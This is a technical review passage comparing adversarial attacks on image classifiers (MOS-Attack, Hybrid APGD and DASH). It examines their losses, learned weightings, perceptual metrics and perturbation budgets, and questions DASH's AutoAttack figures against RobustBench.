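The A2 results suggest that the loss deserves more attention than the update rule. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, combine eight losses: cross-entropy, the CW loss, DLR, a variant of cross-entropy, and four losses that earlier researchers found by automated search. For a single adversarial image, MOS-Attack maximises

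g(δ) = −μ log Σᵢ exp( −Lᵢ(x + δ)/μ ),

where Lᵢ is the i-th loss and μ sets the amount of smoothing. This is a smooth version of the smallest of the losses. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate losses, with weights

wᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ/μ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ/μ).

If three losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 and μ is 0.5, their weights are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, so the lowest loss gets the most weight. MOS-Attack does not learn these weights but computes them at every step directly from the current losses.

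The formula's weakness is that it compares losses on different scales. While the model classifies an input correctly, DLR is at most zero and cross-entropy is positive, so DLR gets more weight regardless of which loss has more room to improve. One of the searched losses sums exp(10pᵢ/max p) over the classes, where pᵢ is the probability of class i. The top class alone contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the formula, taken literally, gives this loss almost no weight. The scales of the losses therefore act as implicit weights, although Guo and colleagues call the method parameter-free.

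MOS-Attack can also work on several adversarial images for each original. For K images, it maximises

g(δ₁, …, δ_K) = −μ log Σᵢ ( Σₖ exp( Lᵢ(x + δₖ)/μ ) )⁻¹.

For each loss, the image on which it is highest now contributes most, so different images can be optimised for different losses. The attack runs for 50 iterations with APGD's step-size rule and momentum, and projects each image separately.

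Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 12 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, using all 10,000 test images, and on five ImageNet models at 4/255, using 5,000 images. Their success rates cover all images, including those the model already misclassified. With five images per original, MOS-Attack's success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than APGD-CE's with five restarts. But cross-entropy is a weak baseline, as Croce and Hein's comparison of losses suggested.

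A better baseline is to run APGD once with each of the eight losses and keep every success. MOS-Attack with five images did better than this ensemble on ten of the 17 models and worse on seven, by at most 0.2 points either way. With eight images, which makes the number of runs equal, MOS-Attack ranged from 0.02 points worse to 0.18 points better on the CIFAR-10 models. Optimising the losses together therefore saves some computation but finds few adversarial examples that separate attacks miss.

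The losses also overlap, so one adversarial image can raise several of them at once. Guo and colleagues checked which losses each important adversarial image raised to at least 75% of the highest value in its set. All eight losses reached that level for 61.3% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet. This explains why a single adversarial image per original came within 0.8 percentage points of the success rate from 40 separate attacks (eight losses with five restarts each).

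They then used the pattern of overlap to pick three of the searched losses and compared them with the combination of cross-entropy, CW and DLR on four models. The table shows success rates with one image per original.

| Model | APGD-CE alone | Cross-entropy, CW and DLR together | Three searched losses together | All eight losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2021) | 31.43% | 31.19% | 33.51% | 33.33% |
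| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2020) | 31.89% | 31.63% | 33.91% | 33.72% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi, 2021) | 30.45% | 30.23% | 33.03% | 32.79% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 59.02% | 58.82% | 60.86% | 60.76% |

On every model, the combination of cross-entropy, CW and DLR is weaker than cross-entropy alone. The choice of losses matters more here than the number. The three losses found by search slightly beat all eight, but the comparison favours them a little, because Guo and colleagues chose them partly from results on these same models.

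### Hybrid APGD: two losses in turn

Cross-entropy and DLR work much better when used one after the other. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity switch between them within a single run of APGD.

Their simplest version, variant A, uses cross-entropy only to compute the initial gradient and DLR for the rest of the run. The initial gradient determines where the DLR search begins, because APGD's first step under ℓ∞ is large enough to move every pixel to an edge of its allowed range (unless the slope for that pixel is zero). Variant B uses the losses in the opposite order.

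Variant A+ adds a few steps before the main DLR search. At each of these steps, it finds the class with the tenth-highest score, which on CIFAR-10 is the lowest, and moves the image away from that class. It tracks the share of images in the batch whose tenth-ranked class stays the same from one step to the next. At the first large jump in this share, it switches to ordinary APGD-DLR. It reuses this switching point, the only setting it takes from data, for later batches. Al-Najjar and Jelasity set the rank to ten and suggest studying other values.

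One of their models, a WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy, is also in Guo and colleagues' test. Both papers report 70.28% robust accuracy for it under APGD-CE, so the other results can go in one table.

| Attack on the shared CIFAR-10 model, 8/255 | Steps per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid APGD, variant B | 100 | 69.55% |
| APGD-DLR | 100 | 68.23% |
| MOS-Attack, one image | 50 | 67.75% |
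| Hybrid APGD, variant A | 100 | 67.67% |
| APGD with eight losses, run separately | 400 | 67.56% |
| MOS-Attack, five images | 250 | 67.51% |
| Hybrid APGD, variant A+ | 100 | 67.44% |
| APGD with eight losses, five restarts each | 2,000 | 67.33% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 900 | 67.29% |

Variant A+ leaves the model with slightly lower accuracy than MOS-Attack with five images does, using less than half the steps and two losses instead of eight. The difference is seven images out of 10,000, so the two attacks are about equally strong. The order of the losses matters more, since variant B is nearly two points weaker than variant A.

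Across all 12 models in the ESANN paper, variant A+ left robust accuracy 0.01 to 0.70 points higher than targeted APGD-DLR. It was five to eight times faster in a single run, but less than twice as fast when Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave it five restarts. Running both attacks and counting a success by either one lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 points compared with the targeted attack alone. Hybrid APGD therefore gives nearly the same measurement in less time.

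Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing APGD-DLR in AutoAttack with one of their variants. The change would mostly help AutoAttack's version for randomised models, since the standard version already includes the targeted attack.

Their test also includes a MeanSparse model for CIFAR-100, apparently the one on RobustBench. Variant A+ leaves 44.67% accuracy and targeted APGD-DLR leaves 44.51%, both more than two percentage points above the 42.25% that RobustBench lists under the adapted attack. Changing the order of the losses doesn't close this gap, because the gradients of both losses pass back through the MeanSparse operator.

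## How DASH learns to weight attacks

DASH, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, averages the finished images of its base attacks using learned weights, then runs the same attacks again starting from that average. Nafi and colleagues tune the weights so that the final image fools the model and still looks like the original. Training adjusts a few dozen weights and leaves the base attacks unchanged, whereas an ordinary attack adjusts 3,072 pixel values for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 for an ImageNet image.

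### Ten base attacks and None

Nafi and colleagues take the base attacks from torchattacks, a public library for the PyTorch software.

| Base attack | How it changes the image | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One signed gradient step | Full budget |
| BIM | Repeated signed steps | 10 steps of 0.01 |
| PGD | The same, from a random starting point | 10 steps of 0.01 |
| MI-FGSM | Signed steps with momentum | Momentum factor 1 |
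| NI-FGSM | The same, with the gradient taken at the point where the momentum is heading | Momentum factor 1 |
| DI-FGSM | Randomly resizes the image before computing the gradient | Resizes with probability 0.7 |
| TI-FGSM | Smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels | Also resizes with probability 0.7 |
| PI-FGSM++ | Spreads the part of a step that exceeds the limit over neighbouring pixels | Projection factor 0.8 |
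| CW | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | c = 10, κ = 0, 100 steps |
| FAB | Looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary | Overshoots the boundary by a factor of 1.05 |

The ℓ∞ attacks have a budget of 7/255, or about 0.027. This budget applies to the change each attack makes to the image it receives, so the total change can exceed 7/255 over several stages. CW has no hard limit.

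Eight of the ten attacks, all except CW and FAB, follow the sign of a gradient, usually of the cross-entropy loss. The pool is therefore less diverse than its size suggests. It includes neither the DLR loss, which helped so much in Croce and Hein's comparison of losses, nor a gradient-free attack such as Square.

An eleventh option, None, returns the image unchanged.

### From candidates to an average

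At each stage, the ten attacks and None turn the incoming image into eleven candidates, x₁ to x₁₁. DASH keeps a parameter αᵢ for each candidate and converts these parameters into weights with a softmax:

wᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σₖ exp(αₖ)

x̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ.

The average x̄ goes to the next stage, which has its own parameters. Nafi and colleagues use three stages in their published training example, so training there adjusts 33 parameters in total. It works as follows:

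1. Draw a batch of images, 64 in the example.
2. Run all the stages with the current weights.
3. Compute the meta-loss, described below, on the final images.
4. Update the parameters with Adam, a common version of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.01.

Training starts from random parameters and repeats this for 100 epochs. DASH then applies the same fixed weights to every image, so only the outputs of the base attacks vary from image to image.

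Softmax weights never reach zero, so DASH has to run every base attack at every stage, even if some contribute almost nothing. With three stages, that makes 30 attacks per image.

### The meta-loss

The meta-loss is

L = 1.3 · p_y(x_a) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x_a)),

where x is the original image, x_a is the output of the last stage, and p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct label. SSIM measures how similar the two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. The first term falls as the model loses confidence in the correct label, and the second falls as the change becomes less visible.

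Neither term counts errors directly. A model with 100 classes can be correct when p_y is 0.3, if every other class has a lower probability, and wrong when p_y is 0.45, if another class has 0.5.

The second term discourages visible changes but doesn't forbid them. PGD can clip an image to a norm limit, but Nafi and colleagues note that no such clipping exists for an exact SSIM limit. They also mention using an SSIM threshold to decide when to stop training, but don't give its value.

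If a model's logits are so large that p_y rounds to 1, the first term has zero gradient, and only the SSIM term can train the weights. DASH would then learn to leave the image unchanged. Base attacks that use cross-entropy have the same weakness, so a better meta-loss alone would not fix this.

### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images:

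SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)].

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, and σₐ_b is the covariance between the two images. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

Three changes to a patch of four grey pixels show how SSIM differs from a norm. Each change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.06. SSIM's constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009, the usual values for pixels between 0 and 1.

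| Original patch | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | (+0.03, +0.03, +0.03, +0.03) | 0.998 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | (+0.03, +0.03, −0.03, −0.03) | 0.959 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (+0.03, +0.03, −0.03, −0.03) | 0.500 |

Brightening the whole patch hardly changes SSIM. Adding a new pattern lowers it a little if the patch already has strong contrast, and by half if the patch was smooth. This roughly matches human vision, since noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass.

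An attack that adjusted individual pixels could use this by moving its changes out of smooth areas. DASH can't do so directly, because SSIM affects only the weights, and each weight applies to every pixel of a candidate. DASH can only favour attacks whose changes happen to be less visible, or shrink the change as a whole.

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a fixed image-recognition network computes for the two images:

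LPIPS(a, b) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖vₗ ⊙ (φₗ(a) − φₗ(b))‖².

The inner sum runs over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in layer l, and φₗ is the list of features at one position. The weights vₗ, which researchers fitted in advance, make some features count more than others. For example, a layer with two positions and weighted squared differences of 0.01 and 0.03 contributes their average, 0.02. Identical images score zero, and lower is better. The score depends on the network, so values from different networks are not comparable.

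FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images instead of two single images. A network, typically one called Inception-v3, computes features for every image, and FID compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½ ),

where r stands for the real images, g for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the adversarial ones have 2.5 and 1.2, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

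Lower is better for FID too, but it doesn't compare each adversarial image with its own original, so a set with a few terrible-looking images can still score well. FID is also noisy on small batches, so Nafi and colleagues report it but don't train on it.

They did try LPIPS in place of SSIM in the meta-loss, on a CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues (2024). SSIM (multiplied by 100) fell from 94.43 to 92.34, and FID rose from 41.08 to 45.89. Oddly, LPIPS also got worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155, although the meta-loss now included it. The scales of the two measures may explain this. With the SSIM version, 1 − SSIM ends at about 0.056, four times the LPIPS score. If the LPIPS term also had a weight of about 1.0, it would have penalised changes to the image much less.

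### The gradient for the last stage

The last stage passes its average directly to the meta-loss, so its gradient is easy to derive. Raising αᵢ slightly increases wᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other weight wₖ at a rate of wᵢwₖ. The average therefore changes at the rate

∂x̄/∂αᵢ = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢ Σₖ wₖxₖ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄).

Let g be the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to the pixels of x̄. By the chain rule,

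∂L/∂αᵢ = wᵢ ⟨g, xᵢ − x̄⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products pixel by pixel. If moving from the average towards candidate i would lower the loss, the inner product is negative, and gradient descent raises αᵢ.

The formula compares each candidate with the current average, so an attack that improves on the original image can still lose weight if the other attacks improve on that image more. The formula uses only the slope of the loss at the average, so whether the candidate itself fools the model doesn't directly affect the attack's weight.

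### One update with three candidates

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.50, 0.50), and there are three candidates with equal parameters, so each has a weight of one third. Their average is (0.51, 0.48). If the meta-loss has a slope of −3 in the first pixel and 2 in the second, brightening the first or darkening the second would lower the loss.

| Candidate | Image | Difference from the average | Inner product with (−3, 2) | Gradient for α |
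|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.02, −0.01) | −0.08 | −0.027 |
| CW | (0.50, 0.47) | (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| None | (0.50, 0.50) | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.07 | 0.023 |

PGD gains weight and the other two lose it. CW loses weight even though darkening the second pixel is a good change, because the average already includes most of that change and CW does nothing for the first pixel.

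Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so on the first update every parameter moves by 0.01, the learning rate, regardless of how large its gradient is. PGD's parameter rises to 0.01 and the other two fall to −0.01. PGD's weight is now 33.8% and the other two attacks have 33.1% each, which lowers the meta-loss by about 0.0005.

Each update changes the weights very little, so the number of updates matters. Nafi and colleagues describe an algorithm that draws one batch per epoch, which would give 100 updates. Each parameter could then move by about 1 in total. If eleven attacks started with equal weights, an attack whose parameter rose at every update while all the others fell would still end with a weight of only about 42%. If an epoch instead covers many batches, the weights can become much more uneven.

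DASH averages the gradient over a batch of images. Suppose the inner product for PGD is −0.08 on one image and 0.06 on another. The average is −0.01, so PGD gains a little weight on both images, even though this makes the result on the second image worse. Unlike A2, DASH has to compromise on one set of weights for all images, but it can store them as a short list of numbers and reuse them. Nafi and colleagues have released learned weights for seven models.

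### How None controls the size of the change

In the first stage, None returns the original image x. If it has weight w₀, and m is the weighted average of the other candidates with their weights rescaled to sum to one, then

x̄ − x = (1 − w₀)(m − x).

A weight of 0.4 on None shrinks the whole change to 60% of its size, so a pixel that the other attacks would move by 0.025 on average moves by 0.015. In later stages, None returns the output of the previous stage, so it shrinks only what the current stage adds.

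Nafi and colleagues trained DASH with five different pools on the same CIFAR-100 model.

| Base attacks | None included | SSIM × 100 | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, MI-FGSM, CW | No | 90.75 | 0.0191 | 60.31 |
| All except FAB | No | 92.35 | 0.0193 | 51.24 |
| FGSM, NI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, CW | Yes | 93.33 | 0.0146 | 49.61 |
| FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, TI-FGSM, PI-FGSM++, CW | Yes | 93.90 | 0.0133 | 45.73 |
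| All ten | Yes | 94.43 | 0.0139 | 41.08 |

The three pools with None score better than the two without it on all three measures. However, no two pools differ only in whether they include None. The closest pair, the second and last rows, also differ in FAB, which searches for small changes and so may account for part of the gap.

Averaging shrinks the change even without None. If two attacks each move every pixel by 0.027 but move a fifth of the pixels in opposite directions, their equal-weight average leaves that fifth unchanged.

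### How gradients reach the earlier stages

The weights of an earlier stage affect the meta-loss only through the attacks that come after it, so their gradient has to pass backwards through those attacks. FGSM computes x + ε · sign(∇L(x)). A tiny change to x normally leaves every sign the same, so the output shifts by exactly as much as the input. The same is true of the other attacks built from signed steps, except at pixels that clipping holds at 0 or 1. A gradient could therefore pass back through these eight attacks unchanged, although it would ignore how a larger shift might alter the later attacks' step directions.

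The torchattacks code does not let gradients pass in this way. Its PGD, CW and FGSM functions detach the image they receive, so PyTorch stops tracking how that image depends on earlier computations. Backpropagation then treats each attack's output as a constant.

If DASH calls these functions without modification, None is the only possible link between the stages. With three stages, the gradient for a first-stage parameter would be

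u₂ · u₃ · wᵢ ⟨g, xᵢ − x̄⟩,

where u₂ and u₃ are the weights on None in the second and third stages, wᵢ, xᵢ and x̄ belong to the first stage, and g is the gradient at the final image. If both None weights are 0.1, only 1% of the gradient gets through. This would matter less than it seems, because Adam largely cancels any factor that stays about the same from one update to the next. The first stage would learn almost as if the gradient had passed through the later attacks unchanged.

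If DASH also detaches the output of None, or leaves None out of the pool, no gradient reaches the earlier stages, so they keep their random starting weights and only the last stage learns.

Nafi and colleagues call DASH "fully differentiable" and say they optimise the weights end to end, but they don't explain how the gradient gets past the base attacks. It is therefore unclear whether or how the earlier stages learn.

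The trained version did better on average, in both success rate and SSIM, than 100 sets of untrained weights drawn at random between 0 and 1. If these random numbers go through the softmax, each of the eleven candidates gets between 3.5% and 21% of the weight, so every random set is fairly close to a plain average. This is good evidence that training improves on nearly equal weights, but it doesn't show that training the earlier stages helps, because training only the last stage could also produce such an improvement.

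### When averaging loses a success

If changes of +e and −e both fool the model, their equal-weight average is the original image, which the model classifies correctly.

A mixture of two successful attacks can fail even on a very simple model. Let d be the change to a single pixel, and suppose the logits are 1.0 for the correct class, 0.8 + 10d for cat and 0.8 − 10d for truck. A change of +0.03 raises cat to 1.1, and a change of −0.03 raises truck to 1.1, so either one causes an error. Mixing the two equally gives d = 0, where the correct class has the highest logit. A mixture causes an error only if |d| exceeds 0.02, which requires a weight of more than 83% on one of the attacks.

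Training may not reach such weights. If the weights start equal, the average is d = 0, where the meta-loss has no slope, so the weights don't change. A small initial difference is enough to move them. If the first attack starts with 60% of the weight, the average is d = 0.006, slightly closer to cat, and the gradient then increases that attack's weight further.

A second stage can also fix the failure without changing the weights. At d = 0.006, moving further towards cat lowers the model's confidence, so an attack that follows the gradient continues to 0.036 and succeeds. Nafi and colleagues introduced multiple stages to help the attack escape poor local optima like this one. However, 0.036 exceeds the original budget of 0.03.

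DASH's narrow pool probably makes cancellation less common, since eight attacks that follow similar gradients will often push a pixel the same way.

Unlike AutoAttack and CAA, DASH outputs only its final image, so it can fail on an image where one of its base attacks succeeds. Checking every candidate would prevent this and take only one forward pass per candidate. But a saved candidate might look worse than the mixture, so DASH would need a rule for how much visible change to accept.

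### Why CW loses weight

Nafi and colleagues plotted the weights for the CIFAR-100 model before and after training. CW started with a large weight, which shrank during training. They attribute its early lead to its strength and the small changes it makes to images. But training starts from random parameters, so a lead before the first update could only be due to chance.

Nafi and colleagues attribute the decline to the gradient inside CW, which is zero once the model is wrong. But that gradient never enters the meta-loss, and CW affects the weights only through the image it returns.

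The CW function in torchattacks saves the misclassified image closest to its input, so an input that the model already misclassifies comes back practically unchanged. CW also returns its input if it never finds a misclassified image. In both cases it has the same effect as None.

Meanwhile, the other attacks keep lowering p_y, which lowers the meta-loss. Suppose an image has just crossed the decision boundary, with p_y = 0.40 and an SSIM of 0.98. Its meta-loss is 1.3 × 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.54. If PGD then brings it to p_y = 0.10 and an SSIM of 0.93, the meta-loss falls to 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20. CW's candidate now appears to hold the attack back relative to the average, so gradient descent lowers CW's weight.

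This should affect the later stages most, where many images are already misclassified. In the first stage, CW still causes correctly classified images to be misclassified, and without a norm limit it can succeed on images where PGD fails. The released weights would make it possible to check this.

Nafi and colleagues accept slightly worse visual similarity to get images that lie further beyond the boundary, because these are more likely to survive JPEG compression and other post-processing defences. Raising κ would normally make CW push images further too, but it would not help with this code when the input is already misclassified, because the function saves the closest misclassified image whatever the value of κ.

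## What DASH gains against adversarially trained models, and at what perturbation size

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DAASH*, the first version of the DASH paper, tested the attack on seven adversarially trained models from RobustBench: three for CIFAR-100, three for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. They skipped undefended models, which existing attacks break easily. For each dataset they drew 1,000 test images at random from those that the model classified correctly, so the success rates leave out the errors a model makes without any attack. (Many of the CIFAR percentages fit 1,024 images, or sixteen batches of 64, better than 1,000.)

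They measured each attack's success once on the images as the attack produced them, and once more after each of four post-processing defences:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.
- Total variation minimisation (TVM), which smooths the image by reducing differences between neighbouring pixels.
- A combination of JPEG, TVM, a reduced number of colour levels and a further denoising method.
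- NRP, a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes.

The attack runs on the model alone and the transformation comes afterwards, so these four results measure whether a finished adversarial image still works after a change the attack didn't include. The average success rate gives all five results equal weight.

The comparison covers seven other attacks. DI-FGSM, PI-FGSM++ and CW are also base attacks inside DASH, and AutoAttack is the fixed ensemble. The other three, DiffPGD, DiffAttack and AdvAD, try to make changes that people won't notice. DiffPGD and DiffAttack use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and steer its denoising towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. AdvAD builds its change through a similar step-by-step process without such a network.

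### Results on one CIFAR-100 model

The table shows the success rates on a WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues, which Nafi and colleagues also used for most of their further tests.

| Attack | Average | Untransformed | JPEG | TVM | Combination | NRP | SSIM × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.77% | 100.00% | 99.90% | 100.00% | 99.32% | 99.61% | 94.43 |
| CW | 84.14% | 100.00% | 87.70% | 96.68% | 78.61% | 57.71% | 94.38 |
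| AdvAD | 79.14% | 82.20% | 82.80% | 81.10% | 81.70% | 67.90% | 83.18 |
| DiffAttack | 77.24% | 77.50% | 77.20% | 77.70% | 77.40% | 76.40% | 91.16 |
| AutoAttack | 76.77% | 82.56% | 81.33% | 79.51% | 80.55% | 59.88% | 92.09 |
| DiffPGD | 75.80% | 76.20% | 76.00% | 75.80% | 75.60% | 75.40% | 91.15 |
| DI-FGSM | 63.72% | 65.20% | 65.49% | 65.35% | 65.55% | 57.03% | 92.08 |
| PI-FGSM++ | 62.20% | 64.41% | 65.78% | 64.32% | 65.64% | 50.86% | 91.12 |

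DASH has the highest average success rate and the highest SSIM, though it leads CW on SSIM by only 0.05. In the abstract of the published paper, Nafi and colleagues report a 20.63% improvement over AdvAD, which is the difference in percentage points between the two average success rates on this one model. The FID improvement of 5.7 in the same sentence of the abstract matches a different CIFAR-100 model; on this model the FID gap is 4.6.

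### The other six models

The next table names each model after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

| Model | DASH, average | Next best attack, average | DASH, untransformed | CW, untransformed | DASH, SSIM × 100 | CW, SSIM × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Cui | 99.77% | CW, 84.14% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.43 | 94.38 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | 99.67% | CW, 83.57% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.73 | 94.55 |
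| CIFAR-100, Addepalli | 99.22% | CW, 84.47% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 95.05 | 95.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 97.20% | CW, 74.78% | 97.62% | 97.27% | 93.89 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10, Cui | 99.61% | DiffAttack, 82.66% | 99.80% | 99.80% | 93.21 | 95.39 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang | 98.71% | DiffAttack, 82.38% | 98.93% | 98.90% | 92.91 | 95.25 |
| ImageNet, Salman | 96.98% | AutoAttack, 91.56% | 98.80% | 98.50% | 96.52 | 97.75 |

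DASH has the highest average on every model. It leads the next best attack by about 15 to 22 points on the CIFAR models and about 5 on ImageNet.

The comparison with the three diffusion-based attacks is the most convincing part. On all seven models, DASH fools the classifier more often than any of them and also scores better on SSIM, LPIPS and FID, so a larger change to the image can't easily explain its higher success rate. SSIM favours DASH because DASH trains its weights on it, but DASH doesn't train on LPIPS or FID. The FID margin over AdvAD is only 0.1 to 0.2 on the CIFAR-10 models. Nafi and colleagues tried several configurations of CW and reported the best one, but they describe no similar tuning for the diffusion-based attacks.

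### Where the lead over CW comes from

On untransformed images, DASH beats CW by at most 0.35 points and ties with it on four of the seven models. CW changes the images less on five models as measured by SSIM, and on four as measured by FID. If the only goal is to fool the model with a small change, CW alone does about as well as DASH's trained mixture of ten attacks.

DASH's lead over CW appears after the transformations. On the CIFAR-100 model by Cui and colleagues, DASH leads by 12.2 points after JPEG, 3.3 after TVM, 20.7 after the combination and 41.9 after NRP. Averaging these four leads with the tie on untransformed images gives the overall lead of 15.6 points, more than half of which comes from NRP.

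This is probably because CW, with its confidence margin κ at zero, stops at the decision boundary, while DASH's meta-loss keeps pushing the image past it. For example, if JPEG compression shifts the difference between two logits by 0.3 towards the correct class, a wrong class that led by 0.1 loses its lead, but one that led by 2 keeps it.

A larger κ would push CW's images past the boundary too, and it should help them survive JPEG as it helps them transfer to other networks. Nafi and colleagues list only a margin of κ = 0, which they call the usual choice. They don't say whether any of the CW configurations they tried used a larger one.

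A fair test would also need different code, because the CW function in torchattacks ignores the margin when it chooses which image to return.

It's hard to predict how such a test would turn out. On two of the CIFAR-100 models, DASH's images remain adversarial after the transformations and still have a slightly higher SSIM than CW's. With a larger κ, CW would have to change the images more, so its SSIM would probably fall further below DASH's. On the CIFAR-10 models, DASH's SSIM is already 1.4 to 2.3 points lower than CW's, so a larger κ could move CW's images further past the boundary before their SSIM dropped to DASH's level.

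Mixing attacks doesn't by itself make images survive transformations. Nafi and colleagues also used DASH to combine four black-box attacks (Sign Flip, RayS, Square and Sign Hunter) on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table shows the results for one of them, a ResNet-18, averaged over five separate sets of 1,000 images.

| Attack | Untransformed | JPEG | TVM | Combination | NRP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
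| Sign Flip | 95.27% | 26.68% | 75.04% | 28.48% | 26.83% | 50.46% |
| RayS | 94.80% | 54.28% | 51.25% | 43.30% | 29.43% | 54.61% |
| Square | 89.16% | 55.43% | 82.03% | 46.21% | 29.57% | 60.48% |
| Sign Hunter | 85.00% | 58.95% | 77.93% | 50.47% | 30.06% | 60.48% |
| DASH | 97.79% | 50.74% | 88.50% | 42.38% | 32.99% | 62.48% |

DASH has the best average, but after JPEG and after the combination it does worse than three of its own base attacks. On the second classifier, a vision transformer, DASH averages 71.11% and Sign Hunter 70.96%. Both figures vary by about 0.6 points between sets, so the two are effectively tied. The near-perfect survival in the white-box experiment therefore probably depends on base attacks that can use gradients to push an image well past the boundary.

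Some of the errors counted as attack successes after a transformation may come from the transformation itself. On the Bartoldson model, PI-FGSM++ succeeds on 45.80% of the untransformed images and 48.46% of the same images after JPEG compression, so compression evidently causes some errors. The main table has no row for unattacked images, so it doesn't show how many errors compression causes alone. This matters little for the comparison between DASH and CW, since the same transformations apply to both.

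### How far three stages can move a pixel

A norm budget would limit all attacks to the same amount of change, but DASH has none for its final image. Each ℓ∞ base attack may move a pixel by up to ε = 7/255 from the image it receives. Leaving CW aside, every candidate in a stage lies within ε of that stage's input, and so does their weighted average. If x₀ is the original image and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the outputs of the three stages, then

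‖x₃ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₀‖∞ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖∞ + ‖x₃ − x₂‖∞ ≤ 3ε = 21/255 ≈ 0.082.

For example, a pixel could go from 0.500 to 0.527 in the first stage, to 0.555 in the second and to 0.582 in the third. CAA would clip the pixel back after each attack, but DASH does not.

The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. For example, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) uses it to chart robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.04% in 2018 to 61.10% for networks trained without extra data. Three stages of DASH allow perturbations more than two and a half times as large as this limit. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, a single stage exceeds the limit and three stages allow perturbations more than five times as large.

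CW can push the total further because it has no hard limit. If CW moves a pixel by 0.20 in the first stage and has a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.020 to the average. The other candidates can contribute up to 0.9 × 7/255, or about 0.025. The pixel can then move by up to about 0.045 after only one stage, which is more than 8/255 (about 0.031).

These figures are maximums. To reach 21/255, nearly all the candidates would have to move a pixel in the same direction in every stage, and None and the SSIM term both limit the change. The main table reports SSIM, LPIPS and FID but no norms, so it doesn't show how close DASH typically comes to these maximums.

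In the first version, Nafi and colleagues wrote that the softmax "ensures that the final combination remains within the original" norm constraints. This is true of one stage if every candidate obeys the same limit, but not of several stages or when CW is in the pool. In the abstract of the published version, they no longer rely on a norm and say they consider SSIM, FID and LPIPS in the perturbation budget instead.

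A budget is a limit that every adversarial example must meet, but DASH only penalises low SSIM in its meta-loss. The reported SSIM is also an average over images. Suppose an attack fools the model on two images, one with an SSIM of 0.99 and the other with 0.87. The success rate is 100% and the average SSIM is 0.93. With a minimum SSIM of 0.90, the second image wouldn't count and the success rate would be 50%. Reporting the share of images that each attack breaks at several SSIM limits would make the perceptual comparison clearer.

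### The AutoAttack figures do not match RobustBench

RobustBench's published results for the same models at a known perturbation size provide an independent check. On the Bartoldson model, which leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, AutoAttack at 8/255 succeeds on 21.3% of the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack ((93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68). Nafi and colleagues, who also count only such images, report a success rate of 73.24%.

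Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-100 (L-inf, epsilon=8/255, test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists two WideResNet-28-10 networks that appear to be the models by Cui and Wang. The same calculation gives a similar mismatch for both.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack at 8/255 | Implied success rate | AutoAttack's success rate in the DASH paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
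| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 73.24% |
| CIFAR-100, Cui | 73.85% | 39.18% | 46.9% | 82.56% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | 72.58% | 38.83% | 46.5% | 83.50% |

The gaps are 36 to 52 points, too large to be due to chance, since a random sample of 1,000 images would typically miss the true rate by one or two points.

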